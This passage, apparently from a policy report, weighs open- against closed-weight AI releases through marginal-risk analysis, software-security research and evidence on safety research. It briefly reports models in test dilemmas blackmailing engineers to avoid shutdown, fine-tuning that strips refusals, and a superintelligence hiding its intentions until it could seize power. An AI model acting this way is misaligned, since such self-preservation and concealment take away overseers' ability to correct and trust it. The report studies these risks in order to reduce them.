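| **Opacity:** developers withhold information for safety reasons | They publish it once the danger has passed, even if it embarrasses them | Reviewers find that much of it was harmless to publish but commercially or legally awkward |

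## The case for holding both sides to the same burden of proof

The open letter's signatories warned against presuming that closed models are safer, and Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic, warned against presuming that open models are. Some researchers and officials accept both warnings. They think anyone who claims a safety benefit for either kind of release should have to show it by comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

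Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both signed the letter, come close to this view in their advice to customers. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes their joint guidance: "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk." The companies write that risk also depends on the use and the safeguards.

### A method for measuring marginal risk

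*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this demand into a six-step method and applies it to two threats, using the evidence available in early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
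| Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have free tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already produce such images, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 |
| Describe the existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Online platforms take down known images |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images and real victims; users can fine-tune open models to depict a particular person |
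| Ask how easily people could defend against it | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep getting the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models already released |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little to the first risk and a considerable amount to the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. On their own, those six studies had not shown an increase in risk, but that doesn't make them wrong or open models safe. Kapoor and colleagues are just as sceptical about closed models, whose safeguards can fail, and about the economic benefits of open ones, which they call largely undocumented.

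The method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of holding the model back. It also misses dangers nobody has thought of, and its conclusions can go out of date. The finding of low risk from software flaws was based partly on the absence of known cases, but by August 2026 Astral Codex Ten was describing AI models as "maybe superhuman" at hacking. That doesn't prove that open models now add much risk, but someone would have to redo the analysis.

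How risky a release appears also depends on the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the previous one. Two developers with equally dangerous models could each justify a release by pointing to the other's. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with an internet search alone, would prevent this, but it would also count risks that older models had already created against each new one. A careful study would report both comparisons.

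Since 2024, people have adopted the idea of marginal risk faster than they have measured the risk itself. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of an open-weight developer, consider it at every stage of their framework. But *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models' safety, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model. Without such tests, nobody can make much progress on the fourth step.

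### The US government's plan: collect, evaluate, act

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on open-weight models, to be prepared by NTIA, the agency to which OpenAI sent its comment on closed control. After 332 comments and two public events, NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) on 30 July. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* lists the three policies the agency considered: restrict the release of weights, monitor the models while preparing to respond, or accept and promote openness. NTIA chose to monitor because the evidence could not show that restrictions were justified, or that they never would be.

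Under NTIA's plan, the government would first collect evidence through research and, where appropriate, compulsory audits and disclosures. It would then evaluate the evidence, partly by measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones in capability. If the risks grew, it would act, possibly by restricting access to some models.

The agency admitted that this plan has a serious weakness, because the evidence for restricting a capability might arrive only after someone had released a model with it. The evidence can also change quickly. In its chapter on *Public Safety*, NTIA wrote that no model, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did. Within a year, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

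President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A month later, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, listed 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI, and found that the United States had only one in place, a government AI institute. Bengio and colleagues report some progress since then, as China, the European Union and the United States have started to require or encourage more disclosure and testing.

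Others have done part of the evaluation that NTIA wanted. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Mozilla estimated in September that the gap in overall abilities was just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Governments therefore have a fair idea of how soon an open model will match a closed one, but there is no agreed level of ability at which this should concern them.

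### Where equal treatment breaks down

Asking both sides for the same proof would be fair if both could supply it and if mistakes in either direction were equally harmful, but neither condition holds.

A developer can publish the weights of a closed model later, but cannot take back the weights of an open one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

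Whether a developer can withdraw a model changes how much evidence its release needs. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $10 million a month, with a 5 per cent chance that it also does $300 million of harm a month, so that the expected harm is $15 million a month. If a closed developer would notice the harm and withdraw the model after one month, the expected harm is $15 million in total. The benefits soon exceed that, so the model is worth offering. If the weights are public, the expected harm is $15 million every month, which is more than the benefits, so the same evidence doesn't justify the release.

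The example assumes that the closed developer notices the harm and acts on it, which the developer ought to prove. Keeping weights closed can also do irreversible harm. If outside researchers with the weights would have found a flaw a year earlier, nobody can undo the harm it did to people in that year. Irreversibility is a reason to ask for more evidence before a release, but it doesn't show that closed models are safer.

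Closed developers hold much of the evidence that their critics would need. If outsiders had to prove that a company's safeguards fail, the company could win the argument by disclosing nothing. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice to companies against describing dangers in writing, since the documents could turn up in court. Some of the evidence may never exist unless the law requires companies to record it.

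Developers of open models have the opposite difficulty, because they cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. CBS News notes that Anthropic could discover people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. A simple count of known misuse will therefore make closed models look worse than they are compared with open ones. The count is more informative when the results of misuse turn up in public. For example, investigators have found that modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that companies that host open models could help with monitoring, although this would miss anyone who runs a model on their own hardware.

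The two sides are more alike in their financial interests. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) argues that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. NVIDIA gains if many companies train models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips, and Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Artzi, a Cornell professor, adds that academics, himself included, support open models because their research depends on them. He also works for Google DeepMind and says he deliberately left Google out of the discussion.

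His point about academics matters because they might otherwise seem neutral. The marginal-risk paper has authors from Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub as well as from universities. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose the business ties of five of its 17 authors. The article later gained a general note about unlisted affiliations. People with a stake in the debate can still be sincere, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that many of the closed companies' safety worries were "very genuinely held". The best protection against bias is evidence that people with no stake in the result can check.

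Both sides should meet the same standard, a comparison with a stated counterfactual, but at different times and in different ways. An open developer needs strong evidence before release because it cannot recall the weights afterward. A closed developer can start with less evidence, provided that it keeps showing outsiders what its monitoring finds and how it responds.

### Waiting for evidence is also a choice

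Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may get stuck with rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A high burden of proof doesn't remove this dilemma, because some default policy has to apply while evidence is gathered, and whoever benefits from that default has little reason to hurry.

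Casper and colleagues argue that demanding too much evidence can prevent people from getting it. Researchers mostly study harms that are easy to measure or have happened before, so a government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect other harms. They cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. They also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research as a way to delay regulation.

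Their solution is to separate substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing certain models. Process rules govern how developers do their work, for instance by requiring them to register their most advanced models, commission outside risk assessments and report serious incidents. Poor understanding can justify postponing a ban, they argue, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would produce the missing evidence.

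People who fear premature rules reply that regulation can also harm people. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk at present is to innovation and liberty if the government favours one kind of model over another. This claim should meet the same burden of proof. Its supporters would need to show what a restriction had prevented people from building, and that they could not have built it with a closed model.

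The two camps are closer on bans than they appear. The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise asks for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can justify delaying those. Process rules are harder to agree on because they affect open and closed developers differently. One of the 15 measures is a regular report on how people use a model after its release, and an open developer would have little to report. Treating a missing report as a violation would amount to a ban on open weights, while exempting open developers would mean that governments learn least about the models that are hardest to observe. Kapoor and colleagues had already warned that open developers could not meet some proposed duties over downstream use.

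### What a quiet record can show

Supporters of either kind of release may point out that no catastrophe has happened so far. If catastrophes occur at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* years without a catastrophe, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*n* a year.

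Three years without a catastrophe cannot exclude a rate of one a year. Excluding a rate of one a decade would take 30 years without a catastrophe. Kimi K3's weights have been public for about four months, and four months without a catastrophe can exclude only rates above about nine a year.

The same reasoning applies to tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which treats safety as "an upper bound, not a zero count", describes an AI evaluation method that produced no false positives on 20 components. The exact upper limit on its false-positive rate was still 13.9 per cent, close to the 15 per cent given by the 3/*n* rule.

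The upper limit is only the highest risk consistent with three years without a catastrophe. We would see the same record if the risk were zero, so it gives no reason to think that a catastrophe is likely. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but models keep improving, so we could learn little about stronger models from even a long record without catastrophes from weak ones. Closed developers can take no more credit for the absence of catastrophes than open ones can. Measuring something that happens more often, such as how many beginners complete a step towards a weapon with a model's help, would produce evidence much sooner.

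### Whether a small disaster would come first

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks society can wait for some of the evidence. He expects open weights to prove unsustainable but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He argues that voters and governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has begun, so campaigners should push for early action only where responding after the first small disaster would be too late.

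By this test, a takeover by superintelligent AI calls for early action, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win. Criminal hacking doesn't, because billions of dollars in damage would provoke a ban long before society collapsed. Biological terrorism worries Alexander more, but he notes that the median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed nobody. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, and that the government would ban everything after an AI-assisted attack that killed two people.

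Alexander himself gives the strongest counterargument, that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two points. By the formula for quiet years, if attempts happen twice a year and the interval lasts two years, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is about 2 per cent. If they happen once every two years and the interval lasts six months, it is 78 per cent. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent and deadlier, and thinks hacking would alarm the public anyway.

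A ban could also stop only the next model, not the existing copies of the one used in the attack. Waiting is reasonable only if the worst harm people can do with those copies is tolerable. Alexander also relies on closed models staying about six months ahead, so that well-behaved ones could help prepare for dangerous open ones. The British and Mozilla estimates roughly support that figure, but nobody has shown that six months would be enough time to prepare.

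In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that releasing open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. He was comparing this with a world where nobody releases such models openly and closed ones have high-quality safeguards. That is a demanding comparison, since Greenblatt doubted whether the safeguards in use at the time were good enough.

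Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest of his estimate must come from a larger increase, deadlier pandemics or attacks that inspire further attacks. He calls the estimate quite uncertain. A reader calculated that the estimated deaths would add about 4 per cent to the average yearly toll of epidemics since 1900. Nobody could check the estimate by waiting, because ruling out an extra risk of 0.1 per cent a year would take about 3,000 years without such a pandemic.

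Yet Greenblatt thinks that releasing these models would probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and believes open weights would reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of AI. He expects takeover and other AI dangers to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, open weights would offset a year of deaths if they reduced the danger by only one part in 16,000. But if they increased it by the same amount, for example by speeding up AI development, the expected death toll would double. The conclusion therefore depends on whether open weights raise or lower the danger, which nobody has measured. Greenblatt adds that the benefits would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

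Alexander and Greenblatt agree that people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against open weights at this stage, but for different reasons. Alexander expects harm to grow in steps that governments will notice, while Greenblatt expects most deaths to come from a pandemic that might arrive without a smaller one first. Alexander treats an early attack as a warning, but Greenblatt fears that its publicity could inspire more attacks. For Alexander, the main benefit of open weights is freedom from control by a few companies, which better safety research would not replace. Greenblatt's case rests on their benefit to safety research, and he would turn against open weights once models could significantly speed up AI development or copy themselves and survive without human help, even if no disaster had happened.

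## What software security found when it tested the same claim

The open letter's analogy with open-source software raises the question of whether publishing a program's code makes it more secure, which software engineers argued about for decades. Supporters of open source often quoted the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote that "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow". Opponents replied that attackers can read the code too. In the 2000s, researchers began to test both views with mathematics and with records of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse the computer running the program.

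### Why openness might make no difference

Ross Anderson proved in 2002 that open and closed systems are equally secure under ideal conditions. He explains the theorem in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

The proof begins with how testing improves a program. If testers come across a flaw at a rate *E*, the chance that it survives *t* hours of testing is *e*^(−*Et*). They find the obvious flaws within minutes, but a large program also has many that turn up only once in thousands of hours. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the remaining flaws together cause failures at a rate of about *K*/*t*, so doubling the testing time roughly halves the failure rate. *K* depends on how good the code was at the start.

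Now suppose the developer hides the source code, the text that programmers write and read, and this makes flaws λ times harder to find for both attackers and testers. If λ is 5, a flaw that would have taken either group 10 minutes to find takes 50. The attackers' slower progress alone would reduce the failure rate to *K*/(λ*t*). But the testers' *t* hours of work achieve only as much as *t*/λ hours would have achieved with the code, so they leave more flaws for attackers to find. Replacing *t* with *t*/λ gives *K*/(λ × *t*/λ), which is *K*/*t*, the same failure rate as before the code was hidden.

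Anderson argues that outsiders' testing of a closed product soon outweighs that of the developer's own staff, even if hiding the code makes flaws 100 times harder to find. The staff can read the code, which seems to give defenders an advantage, but he says a company may have dozens of such testers, while tens of thousands of outsiders try the product without seeing the code before its full release.

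The proof assumes that a program has many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson didn't think real systems met these conditions. He wanted the theorem to draw attention to the ways they don't, and he listed more than a dozen.

Several of these favour attackers. Users install patches (corrections to the code) late, so most attacks on networks at the time exploited flaws that vendors had already patched. Flaws can also be related, so finding one can lead to others. Few outsiders had examined the processors that protect cash-machine PINs until researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others then found so many more that the technology became largely ineffective.

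An attacker also needs only one flaw. In Anderson's example, a program has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker who can use any of them finds one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is about 0.1 per cent.

Other conditions count against closed developers. Anderson's research group often encountered vendors that kept quiet about flaws and patched them only when forced to, for example by television publicity. Programmers may also write more carefully when they know strangers will read their code. The theorem cannot show which of these effects is largest in practice.

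### Open and closed products compared

In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, Schryen (2011) compared eight open-source and nine closed products. Most had a counterpart that did the same job, such as the browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer. He took their published vulnerabilities from a US government database and checked by hand which ones the vendors had patched.

| | Open-source products | Closed products |
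|---|---|---|
| Severity of flaws, from 0 to 10 (median) | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of flaws that were highly severe (median) | 30% | 46% |
| Share of published flaws left unpatched (median) | 18% | 30% |
| Share of published flaws left unpatched (range) | 5–26% | 4–66% |

All three medians favour open source, but Schryen concluded that the difference between the groups was not significant. If the two groups were really alike, a gap in severity this large would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time, and the gap in highly severe flaws about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. A test of only 17 products could easily miss a real difference, so the result doesn't prove that openness has no effect.

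The differences among closed products were much larger than the difference between open and closed products as groups. Microsoft, which made six of the nine closed products, left 4 per cent of the published flaws in Office 2003 unpatched but 66 per cent of those in Internet Explorer 7. Schryen therefore thought that a vendor's policy mattered more than whether its code was open. His comparison leaves out unpublished flaws, which closed vendors may find easier to keep secret.

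If scrutiny makes a program safer, people should eventually find fewer new flaws. In 12 of Schryen's 17 products, they kept reporting new ones at a steady rate. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers had long put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that people had found about two-thirds of all the original flaws by the end.

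So the number of remaining flaws did fall, but slowly. Although anyone could read the code and its developers had already audited it extensively, the original flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how many people were looking for flaws, so some of the apparent decline may reflect waning interest. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age, although newer code was not necessarily safer than old code. Both are open source, so this evidence cannot show whether closed programs improve more slowly.

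### Whether fixing a flaw prevents an attack

Fixing a flaw prevents attacks only if attackers would otherwise have found it. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) used this point to question whether people should look for flaws and publish them at all. A published patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

Suppose attacks after a flaw is published would do damage *A*, and attackers who found the flaw first would do extra damage *S* in secret before anyone noticed. If *p* is the chance that attackers would find the flaw on their own, publishing it reduces expected damage only if *p*(*S* + *A*) is greater than *A*. For example, if attacks after publication would cost $100 million and secret attacks would add $20 million, *p* has to exceed 83 per cent.

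Rescorla thought the real figure might be close to zero. He examined 1,391 vulnerabilities and, in a separate analysis, two open and two closed operating systems, and found little evidence that flaws were running out. If the supply of flaws is nearly unlimited, two people searching at random will hardly ever find the same flaw. He added that even if attackers were certain to find every flaw eventually, most people would rather suffer the damage later than now.

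Rescorla admitted that his data were poor, and the more careful records from OpenBSD suggest the opposite. People also don't search for flaws at random. They use similar tools, and when someone discovers a new type of flaw, many others immediately look for more examples. On a mailing list in June 2004, Rescorla conceded that the extent of rediscovery was "certainly an open question".

Ozment answered him a year later in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, which examined 182 flaws for which Microsoft had credited outside finders. For 14 of them, or 7.7 per cent, at least two people had found the flaw independently. He could count only finders who reported a flaw before Microsoft patched it, so the true figure was probably higher.

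In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris studied records of more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They found that different parties had reported the same flaw in 12.7 per cent of cases, with rates from 10.8 per cent for Chrome to 21.9 per cent for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software had generated.

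The research organisation RAND had rarer data, which included flaws still unknown to the public. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart, estimated that other people found about 5.7 per cent of such flaws each year, and that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or longer, according to The Intercept (2017). If the yearly rate stayed constant, the chance of somebody else finding a flaw within 6.9 years would be about a third.

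These studies could not observe attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* criticizes the RAND figures for this and adds that the dataset was small and perhaps unusual. The figures also predate AI models that search for flaws. If attackers and defenders use the same models, they will probably find more of the same flaws. In 2026 an OpenAI security tool independently found vulnerable code matching four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a common networking program. That share is far above the older estimates, though one example cannot establish a rate.

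At a rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent, publication is worthwhile under Rescorla's formula only if secret attacks would do almost seven times as much damage as attacks after publication. At that rate, most repairs would prevent little damage unless users installed patches so quickly that publication did hardly any harm. Rescorla recommended automatic patching for this reason. But his formula leaves out the effect of publication on vendors. Ozment describes a study by Arora and colleagues in which immediate publication made vendors more likely to release a patch, and to release it sooner.

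### How well the comparison fits AI models

A programmer can read source code and find the line that fails to check a password, but nobody can read a model's weights this way, because no single number among the billions contains the rule for refusing a request.

Supporters of open weights can reply that people don't need to read a system to find its flaws. Anderson defined open and closed systems only by how hard it is to find and fix vulnerabilities, and many software testers never look at the code but feed a program unusual inputs and watch for failures. People who have a model's weights can probe it in the same way for as long as they like, compare its answers before and after fine-tuning, and study its internal activity with tools such as Gemma Scope. Weights may speed up the search less than source code does, but in Anderson's ideal world the size of λ makes no difference, since it affects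 attackers and defenders equally.

This reply doesn't solve the problem of repair. Anderson's proof assumes that developers fix each flaw as soon as someone finds it. Programmers can often correct a faulty line of code and send out an update, but flaws in a model's weights are hard to remove reliably. Late patching was already one reason Anderson's equality failed for software, and some copies of an open-weight model will never be patched. In Rescorla's formula, those copies increase the damage after publication, because a newly published way around the model's refusals keeps working on them.

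A hospital whose model recommends wrong doses will want the improved version, as it would with faulty software, but criminals will keep the old copy of a model they can misuse. The comparison with software is therefore more useful for accidents than for misuse. It works best for the code around a model, such as the programs that run it or connect it to other systems, because people can read and patch that code like any other software.

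Misuse also differs from anything these researchers counted. A browser is dangerous mainly when a flaw lets an attacker in, but a capable model can help an attacker while working as its developer intended, so fixing all its flaws wouldn't prevent misuse. Free hacking tools would be a closer comparison, because defenders use them to test their own networks and criminals use them to break into other people's. The studies of browsers and operating systems contain no evidence about the marginal risk of releasing such a tool.

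Closed models also differ from closed software. Customers run Windows on their own computers, where attackers can disassemble it and where patches may arrive late or never. A closed AI developer can change its model or filter for all users at once, without revealing what was wrong. Rescorla noted that the ability to fix flaws quietly might make finding them worthwhile even when publishing them does more harm than good, and that open-source projects generally can't make quiet fixes. The closed developer's staff can also study the weights, while outsiders see little more than the model's answers. This could give defenders a lasting advantage if the staff do enough testing to outweigh the work of outsiders. Anderson thought that much testing was unlikely for commercial software. Whether defenders gain this advantage with AI models depends partly on how often outside examiners find flaws that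 the staff missed.

But a company that can repair a flaw quickly may still choose not to. Microsoft fully controlled Internet Explorer's code and left two-thirds of the browser's published flaws unpatched. If AI companies respond to publicity as the software vendors in Arora's study did, they will repair more flaws when outsiders are free to publish them. A developer can allow outsiders to publish flaws without releasing the model's weights.

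## Whether open weights lead to more and better safety research

Besides looking for flaws, outsiders can use a model's weights to study why models misbehave and how to prevent it. Supporters of open weights expect this research to make AI safer, but for years they had little evidence beyond download counts and individual examples. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025) is more systematic. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), read several hundred papers to see what researchers had done with open and closed models.

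### What researchers do with the weights

Miller and colleagues chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and searched for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. For each family they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers. In 258 of these 557 papers, researchers had used a model in a way that needed its weights. Miller and colleagues also reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3. In 129 of those, researchers had used the models, always by sending prompts and studying the answers. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, which brought the closed-model total to 137.

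From these papers they identified eight kinds of use, five of which were possible only with the weights.

| Use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a task or subject | 67% | Partly |
| Examination | Study the model's weights and internal activity | 27% | Partly |
| Compression | Shrink the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware | 27% | No |
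| Modification | Change the model in other ways, such as editing single layers | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | Add general knowledge with a large new body of text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merge models, or join a text model to an image model | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how well the model runs on different chips | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Send questions and study the answers | Not counted | Yes |

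The last column describes what companies offered, which is less than they could offer. Miller and colleagues note that a closed developer could give researchers much deeper access through its API, but has commercial reasons not to. Researchers who rely on an API also depend on the company's decisions. During the study, OpenAI halved the amount of data customers could upload for fine-tuning.

The study's design makes the contrast look sharper than it is. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so their sample cannot be used to estimate how often people who use open models need the weights. The sample also includes only published papers from 2019 to 2024, most of them highly cited. Still, the study is good evidence that access to weights widens the range of questions researchers can ask.

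Many of those questions have little to do with safety, since the study covers research of every kind. One of its most influential examples is a 2022 paper on modifying GPT-2 to process long texts with less memory and computing power, a technique many developers adopted. Open weights therefore help people make AI more capable as well as safer, and Greenblatt thought speeding up AI development was one way they might do harm.

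The sample does include safety research. A team in Singapore identified the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that mattered most for refusing harmful requests, then edited those layers to make the models harder to manipulate. Nobody could have done that through an API. But one of the more worrying safety findings in the study came partly from a closed model. Researchers used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, which weakened its refusals. Fine-tuning it on about 50,000 harmless examples also unintentionally weakened them.

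### What counts of safety papers can tell

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. Only one involved deliberately creating a misbehaving model to study it, and none dealt with risks from several AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting both subjects, so progress might depend on outsiders.

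In a later and much larger count, a language model used titles and abstracts to identify 2,328 safety papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and mid-2026. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent over that period. Google DeepMind's staff appeared on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, so at most about a tenth had an author from any of the three companies. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers.

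These figures suggest that outsiders write most published safety research, but not that they need open weights to do it. Neither count includes data on which models the researchers used. Company researchers also use open models, and half of the open-weight papers in the CSET sample had at least one author from a company. Open weights also can't account for all the growth since 2019, because interest in AI safety grew over the same period for many other reasons.

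The counts also miss a lot of work. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies leave some safety research unpublished, either to avoid helping attackers or to keep an advantage over competitors. One critic estimated that Delaney and colleagues' search missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability research. The conference count leaves out blog posts and papers never submitted to a conference, which make up much of the field's work.

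Some critics object to counting papers because a single method that every developer adopts could matter more than a hundred papers that none of them use. Others see the small number of papers from companies as a sign that most safety research happens elsewhere. Both views are reasonable, since a count measures activity rather than usefulness. Checking whether developers used individual findings is slower, but it comes closer to measuring what matters for safety.

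### Findings that changed deployed models

Activation probes are one example of research on open models that a closed developer has adopted. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and flags signs of trouble, such as a dangerous request. It can reuse calculations the model has already made, so it takes much less computation than having a second model read the whole conversation. Outsiders cannot build one through an ordinary API.

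In 2025, researchers using open Llama models showed that probes could detect high-stakes conversations and an intention to deceive. Google DeepMind then developed probes for its closed Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits this earlier research. Open weights seem to have contributed to a closed model's safeguards, though perhaps only by saving time, because Google has Gemini's weights and could have done the early experiments itself.

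Another case began inside Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first family of models whose alignment the company assessed during training. One problem the company found was agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions on its own initiative. In fictional dilemmas, for example, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

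Anthropic's researchers first trained the model on scenarios very similar to the test. It then blackmailed people much less often but did no better on a separate assessment of its behaviour. Training worked more broadly when it included documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about AIs acting admirably. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter account for the public, presents these lessons alongside changes to the company's training. The finding affected how a developer builds its models, and it didn't depend on anyone publishing weights.

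*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a closely related study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used open Llama and Qwen models. The researchers first trained the models on artificial documents about how an AI should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents used in the first stage. The method also substantially reduced agentic misalignment.

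At least three people worked on both projects, so ideas could easily have passed between them, although the publication dates don't show in which direction. Anthropic could also have given its fellows a small private model, so open weights were convenient for this research but may not have been necessary.

In both cases, the people who changed a deployed model worked for its developer. Outsiders can make the same discovery, but they then have to persuade a company to use it. Closed companies choose which successes to publish, so these cases don't show that they are better at safety research. The researchers also tested only how models behave, not whether fewer people came to harm.

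### Safeguards for models that anyone can alter

NVIDIA and the letter's other signatories think open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Anthropic denies that they necessarily do, but the two sides may be talking about different things. Access to weights helps researchers invent and test safeguards for AI in general, as the work on probes suggests. Protecting the open model itself is harder, because the safeguard has to survive changes made by people who want to remove it.

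The most promising approach so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which takes more work than removing its refusals. The UK AI Security Institute tested this approach with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), using fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers used a list of keywords to pick out suspect documents. In one version, a small AI model then checked some of those documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

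They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about the subject that had been filtered out. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Earlier defences had mostly failed within a few hundred steps.

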